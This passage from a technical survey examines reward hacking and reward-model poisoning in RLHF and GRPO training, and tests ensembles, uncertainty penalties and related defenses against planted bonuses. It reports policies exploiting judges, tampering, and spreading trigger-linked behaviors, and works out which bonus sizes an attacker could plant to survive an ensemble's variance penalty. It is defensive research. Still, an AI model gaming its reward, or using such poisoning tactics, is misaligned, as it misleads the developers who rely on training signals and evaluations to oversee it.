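Correct answers were also scarce in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), the source of the ten runs mentioned earlier, five of which collapsed. A 0.5-billion-parameter model answered math problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model judged the answers. In one collapsing run, the answers were coherent up to step 149 and empty by step 170. By a rough automatic check, only about 15% of answers across the ten runs were correct. If every problem were equally hard, about half of the groups of four answers would contain no correct one, and in those groups an empty answer that the judge accepted would get the largest advantage.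 The averages don't show whether accuracy had flattened before each collapse. But a 7-billion-parameter policy, which solved more problems, exploited the judge less.

Mahmoud and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, come closer to measuring what the hypothesis predicts. They trained models on medical questions, using a judge that credited each answer for the criteria it appeared to meet from a list. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. Later gains under the weak judge therefore contained more error, as the hypothesis predicts, but this would also happen if the policy simply got better at exploiting the judge.

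Some reward errors take over before the policy has finished learning from the clean part of the reward. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded near misses in arithmetic, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, which left little signal for further improvement.

### Telling a late takeover from slow growth

A rare behavior that grows slowly, as described earlier, produces much the same curve as a late takeover, even though the bonus has the same influence throughout training. Rando and Tramèr found that a second PPO epoch lowered their poisoning threshold, which fits both explanations.

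The two explanations differ in how fast the behavior spreads from a given starting rate. In the two-outcome policy with GRPO's division, the logarithm of the odds of S grows at the rate

b · p(1 − p) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt. If slow growth is the whole story, σ hardly changes and the speed depends only on p. In a late takeover, σ falls as the clean scores converge, so the behavior spreads faster from the same p.

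A developer could test this by training both the original model and a model already trained on a clean reward with the same corrupted reward. Both must start with the same p, which may require adding a few demonstrations to one model's fine-tuning data. For b = 0.3 and a starting rate of 1%, the formula predicts that the behavior takes less than an eighth as long to reach 50% if the clean variance is 0.01 instead of 1. If slow growth were the only cause, both models would take equally long. For a finished run, the developer could sample many responses at each checkpoint and record p, the variance of the clean scores, and the covariance between clean score and the behavior. This is less convincing than the controlled comparison because it requires trustworthy scores and because p and the clean variance usually change together.

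Wu and Tang came close to such a test by limiting how many correct responses could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit in steps from 50 to 10 out of 256 responses, tampering returned sooner each time in both models. The models and the possible reward for tampering stayed the same, so the amount of honest reward available must have affected the timing. Easier problems, which increased that amount, prevented the return in Phi-4-mini but not in Llama-3.2-3B. These results support the idea that honest and corrupted reward compete, but they don't show that a bonus takes over once most responses are good, because successful responses were scarce throughout.

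### Where the pressure goes when a developer removes one bias

A developer can also shrink clean differences by changing the reward. Suppose the scores for a prompt have a variance of 0.1 without the planted bonus, and an accidental preference for long answers accounts for 0.09 of it. Removing that preference leaves 0.01, so the bonus's share of the total variance rises from 7.5% to 45% without any training.

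In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, where correcting one bias can lead the policy to exploit another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and an ordinary reward model, then repeated the training with a per-token penalty at two strengths. They did four runs of 600 steps in each setting.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
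| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Expressed confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was correct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty worked. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level, which indicates that the penalty caused the shift.

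Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. Shortening the answers may explain part of it more directly, since cutting words removes qualifications and leaves less room to work out an answer. Accuracy also falls much more than confidence rises, so overconfidence may not be the main cause of the drop in accuracy.

The formula for the optimal policy shows when a penalty on one feature affects another. If length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution in the reference policy, a penalty of k points per token changes average confidence by

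−k · covariance(length, confidence) / β

The penalty raises confidence if shorter answers tend to be more confident. If length and confidence are unrelated, the penalty doesn't affect confidence at the optimum, although GRPO's division could still make any other bias grow faster during training.

Such a correlation does not guarantee a visible shift. Eight models wrote 14,375 replies to people who described a personal conflict in which others had judged them at fault. The replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in flattery during their training runs, even though this difference suggests that a length penalty might encourage it.

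They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses, even one with perfect quality scores, can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, because the outcome depends on which responses the policy produces after the correction. They recommend running best-of-n or a short training run with the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the output. These measurements would catch common side effects but miss a planted preference for a brand unless someone thought to count brand names.

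### Can a developer stop in time?

If corruption takes over late, stopping early should preserve most of the useful learning. But the developer has to notice the turning point, and can't do so from the training reward. Moya and colleagues prove that if every judgment comes from the checker, the complete training record has the same distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. A sudden rise in reward might come from corruption, as it did near step 450 in Huang and colleagues' experiment, or from real improvement. Huang and colleagues recognized the problem by having GPT-4o judge answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint.

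Even well-timed stopping may give worse results than training with a better reward. Huang and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which approximates perfect timing. On the first math dataset, the best checkpoint of the corrupted run averaged 55.6 across six benchmarks. Training with rules alone reached 55.0, and training with rules plus the small verifier, without fine-tuning the verifier, reached 57.3. On the second dataset, the best corrupted checkpoint scored 55.5, below the 58.7 from rules alone. Both runs lasted 700 steps, but the corrupted one had gone wrong by step 400, so it had less time to learn. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the best and the final checkpoint, along with a trusted score next to the training reward.

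Other runs had no good stopping point. The models in Wu and Tang's experiment had learned little by the time tampering returned. In the simulation where half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, accuracy fell from the first update.

Early stopping is more promising against a rare behavior that grows slowly. Most of that growth comes late, so a short run would leave the behavior rare even if nobody knew it existed. The protection ends if someone resumes training with the same reward.

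A stopping rule based on average quality may never stop training when the reward contains a planted bonus. If the bonus favors good recipes that name a certain olive oil, quality can keep rising as the model names the brand more often, just as quality rose while the keyword spread in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. If the bonus depends on a trigger in the prompt, quality may fall only on prompts that the developer never tests.

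Instead of stopping training, a developer can use trusted judgments to correct the updates. Moya and colleagues' method checks accepted answers and lowers the probability of those found to be wrong, while trying not to slow the growth of the training reward. They tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker that accepted or rejected answers looked only at the last two digits. Ordinary GRPO ended with 99.4% of answers accepted but only 2.2% correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the method checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when it checked a quarter of them.

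In that test, wrong answers of one known kind made up 30% of the fine-tuning examples, so they were common from the start. Random checks would seldom find a rare planted behavior, and reviewers might not recognize it as an error.

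## Do reward ensembles and uncertainty penalties dilute the corruption?

Trusted judgments are expensive, so some methods look for signs of error in the reward models themselves. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. An uncertainty penalty lowers a response's score when those models disagree or when the response looks unfamiliar. Researchers designed these methods for accidental errors. When the error is deliberate, an ensemble can greatly weaken a bonus that only a few of its members have learned, but it has no effect on one that they have all learned.

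Reward ensembles and uncertainty penalties rely on a link between error and uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) formally assumes that the more the models or the annotators disagree about a reward, the larger its error may be. Singha's method gives uncertain rewards less weight, and it cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and robot simulations. A poisoned reward can break the assumption, because several models may all give S the same two extra points.

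### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for combining the scores r₁, …, r_k that k reward models give to the same response:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst case = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance-penalized = mean − λ · (variance of r₁, …, r_k)

Suppose five reward models agree, except that one gives S a bonus of 2 points. The mean leaves a bonus of 2/5, or 0.4, and the minimum leaves none. The variance of the five bonuses is 0.64, so the third rule leaves 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.08 with λ = 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n. The table also includes the median, another common rule.

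| Models that learned the bonus | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.72 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.28 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would show S in 0.2% of responses with a bonus of 0.08, 5% with a bonus of 0.4, and nearly all with a bonus of 2.

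The variance penalty grows with the square of the bonus, so an attacker can gain more from a moderate bonus than from a large one. If one model in five is poisoned, the attacker keeps the most, 0.125 points, with a bonus of 1.25. Bonuses of 0.5 and 2 each leave 0.08 points, and a bonus of 4 leaves −0.48, which would discourage S. Even a small remainder can matter in GRPO, which turns it into a full-size advantage when the other scores in the group tie.

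The minimum is also less safe than the table suggests. The Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the difference between two scores, so the poisoned model could give S its ordinary score and everything else 2 points less. The minimum would then be 0 for S and −2 for the alternatives, which preserves the full 2-point bonus. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that such shifts make the minimum and the median meaningless. They add a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. If, with this term, the poisoned model gives S +1 and its rival −1 while the honest models give both 0, the minimum still leaves a gap of 1 point, compared with 0.4 for the mean and none for the median.

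### Which models learn the poison?

The usual ways of building an ensemble expose more than one member to poisoned data. Coste and colleagues trained all five of their reward models on the same data and varied only the random seed. If someone had poisoned that data, every model would have trained on every poisoned pair.

Splitting the data at random among the reward models changes little. Suppose a developer divides 40,000 pairs, 5% of them poisoned, equally among five models. Each model gets 8,000 pairs, including about 400 poisoned ones, and its poisoned share will rarely be below 4.5% or above 5.5%. The labels in the triggered group favor S by about the same odds in every part, so each model learns about the same bonus.

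Splitting the training data randomly across the ensemble does reduce the number of poisoned pairs per model. The smallest number Rando and Tramèr used, 212, would fall to about 42 per model, which may be too few for a reward model to learn the trigger.

Splitting by source may work better. If the 40,000 pairs come in equal parts from five suppliers and one supplier contributed all 2,000 poisoned pairs, a quarter of that supplier's data is bad, but the other four models train on none of the poisoned pairs. A median of the five scores could then remove the bonus. The protection fails if the attacker contributes to several suppliers or if the suppliers reuse the same public dataset. Splitting also leaves each model with only a fifth of the data, and honest differences between suppliers create disagreement that would lower the reward under a variance penalty.

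Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend a different separation, between the reward model's data and the language model's. This prevents one batch of poisoned data from both creating the bonus and making the behavior common enough to earn it, but it does not make reward models disagree.

Developers can also try to clean the data before training. *SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models' internal features, mentions several methods that filter preference data using heuristics or ensembles, including COBRA. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider detection ineffective against their attack because the poisoned preferences are hard to spot.

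*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats wrong labels as rare outliers and estimates them together with the reward. It proves that this recovers the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. An attacker who poisons a fixed 1% of the data violates that condition, because the number of wrong labels then grows in proportion to the dataset. Poisoned labels on triggered prompts also agree with one another, so a reward model can fit them by learning the trigger, without treating them as outliers.

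### How ensembles handled accidental errors

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In half the experiments, they flipped 25% of its labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles achieved a final true score about 30% higher than a single reward model's when labels were clean and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The true score did not decline under the worst-case or variance-penalized rules, even at n = 12,500, but it did decline under the mean when labels were noisy.

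With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but they eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of β = 0.01. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to do the same, and that larger penalty noticeably lowered the final score.

An ensemble is well suited to random label flips because each member fits them somewhat differently, so the members tend to overrate different responses. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance among the five members' scores grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only about 20% under the variance penalty. A targeted poison in the shared data would instead give all five models the same preference, leaving little variance to penalize.

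Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, mostly on human preferences. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When they used best-of-n selection to summarize Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with a pretraining ensemble.

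Even the more diverse ensembles shared some errors. In one preference dataset, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After PPO, about half of the policy's responses were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members individually. Summaries in another task doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the training data, into a region where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Every member would learn a planted preference directly from the poisoned pairs, without needing to extrapolate.

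Combining reward models from different developers would not guarantee that their errors are independent either. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that state-of-the-art reward models share several biases, including favoring answers that agree with the user and answers that appear in a certain position.

### Why agreement cannot rule out a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If k models have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent models would:

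k / ( 1 + (k − 1) · ρ )

Five models count as five independent models when ρ = 0, as about 1.7 when ρ = 0.5, and as one when ρ = 1. In one test, a panel of four counted as about 1.5.

They also prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share, because the scores would be the same if the error were part of true quality. If five models all rate S two points higher, for example, S may really be better or an attacker may have planted the preference. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as human judgments or the clean reward model that Baumgärtner and colleagues used for reranking.

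How the reward models were combined made little difference to answer quality in one test. Afrin and Shihab combined five reward models in several ways to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Using the mean of their scores gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, and no other method differed from this by more than chance could explain. But the language model was so weak that most problems had no correct answer among the 32, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

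### Tests on a planted bias

Hahm and colleagues tested three special kinds of reward model on their planted bias toward the keyword "AI". The table shows how high the keyword's rate rose from 19.4% under PPO, and how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's, where 50% means no improvement.

| Reward model | Highest keyword rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
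| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |

WARM averages the weights of several reward models into one. Its members start from the same model and learn from the same preferences, so averaging preserves what they share, including the bias. InfoRM limits how much information about a response can reach the score, in the hope of discarding irrelevant features. RRM adds altered training examples meant to separate relevant features from accidental ones.

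InfoRM and RRM may only have slowed learning, since the keyword rate and quality rose together. A fairer test would compare them with an ordinary PPO run stopped at the same win rate. In best-of-n, which involves no gradual learning by the policy, the keyword rate and the win rate rose almost identically for all three reward models as n grew.

The setup was also an unusually hard test for these methods, because the answers with the keyword were actually better. A method that failed here might still weaken a bonus unrelated to quality.

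Hahm and colleagues also repeated the whole RLHF process. In each new round, the best model so far answered 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers. They added these rankings to the earlier preference data, trained a new reward model, and restarted PPO from the original language model. The keyword spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, quality was also improving more slowly.

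The later rounds worked because the best models used the keyword in nearly every answer. Both answers in a new pair then contained it, so the label did not depend on the keyword, and training on these pairs weakened the link between the keyword and being preferred. This requires fresh labels that the attacker does not control. If the behavior appears only after a trigger in the prompt, the new prompts must also include that trigger.

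Another approach is to look for the pattern in the language model's own answers. Hahm and colleagues sampled 512 answers per prompt and tested whether their internal representations formed two groups that differed in reward. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and 2 for an ordinary one, and the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was the trigger, "can you". But its false-positive rate was 56%, and it would often miss rare behavior, because for p = 0.001 there is a 60% chance that 512 answers contain no example.

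### Giving fragile updates less weight

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces SignCert-PO, which needs only one reward model. The method gives a response less weight if a small change to the reward model would flip the sign of the response's advantage.

Reward models usually compute the score as a weighted sum of internal features. Let A be the response's advantage and d the distance between its features and the group's average features. For Dr. GRPO, the smallest change in the weights that can flip the sign of A has size

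Δ = |A| / d

and SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by

1 − ε / Δ

The threshold ε adjusts so that a chosen fraction of the responses in each batch falls below it. Those responses get a negative multiplier, which reverses their updates.

Suppose a response in S has an advantage of 2 at a distance of 5, so Δ is 0.4. An honest response has an advantage of 0.3 at a distance of 4, so Δ is 0.075. With ε = 0.1, the response in S keeps 75% of its advantage, while training now discourages the honest response. The method cannot distinguish a preference that the reward model learned firmly from one that is correct. It could still dilute a weak bonus, because a weak bonus produces a small advantage that is easy to flip.

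These predictions rest on the formula alone, because the experiments covered only accidental errors. The paper compared methods on Reddit summaries and general instructions, with a separate, stronger model as the judge. With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO's summaries beat human-written ones 60.0% of the time, compared with 21.0% for Dr. GRPO. A variance-penalized ensemble of three smaller reward models reached 6.1%, much worse than Coste and colleagues' work would suggest. With Qwen2.5 3B, SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO were nearly equal, at 91.2% and 89.9%.

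SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model was trained on little preference data, as one would expect if it mainly filters out uncertain judgments. It did not replace the KL penalty, since the true reward collapsed at β = 0.001 with or without SignCert-PO.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on responses that the language model typically writes. The network predicts less accurately on unusual responses, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Best-of-n then selects the response with the highest value of

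score − λ · prediction error

On grade-school math problems, a Llama model's accuracy under ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it was 81.1% at the same n. The benefit partly carried over to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that the small network had not trained on. There, the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 from 1.7% to 11.0%, but choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model reached 22.1%.

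The paper did not test a poisoned reward model. Under its formula, a response with a bonus of b beats an otherwise equal response unless its prediction error is larger by at least b/λ. The penalty might therefore cancel a bonus for gibberish, but it would probably take little from a fluent recipe that names an attacker's olive oil, because that recipe looks much like any other. If the language model already names the brand in 2% of its answers, the network may have trained on some of those answers.

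The penalty's effect would also depend on where the trigger appears. A strange word in a response could produce internal features that the network predicts badly, which would lower that response's score. But if the word is in the prompt, every response to it may look unfamiliar, and a penalty that all of them share does not change which one is selected. InferenceTimePessimism does not need to recognize S, because it limits how far selection can raise the probability of any rare response, familiar or not.
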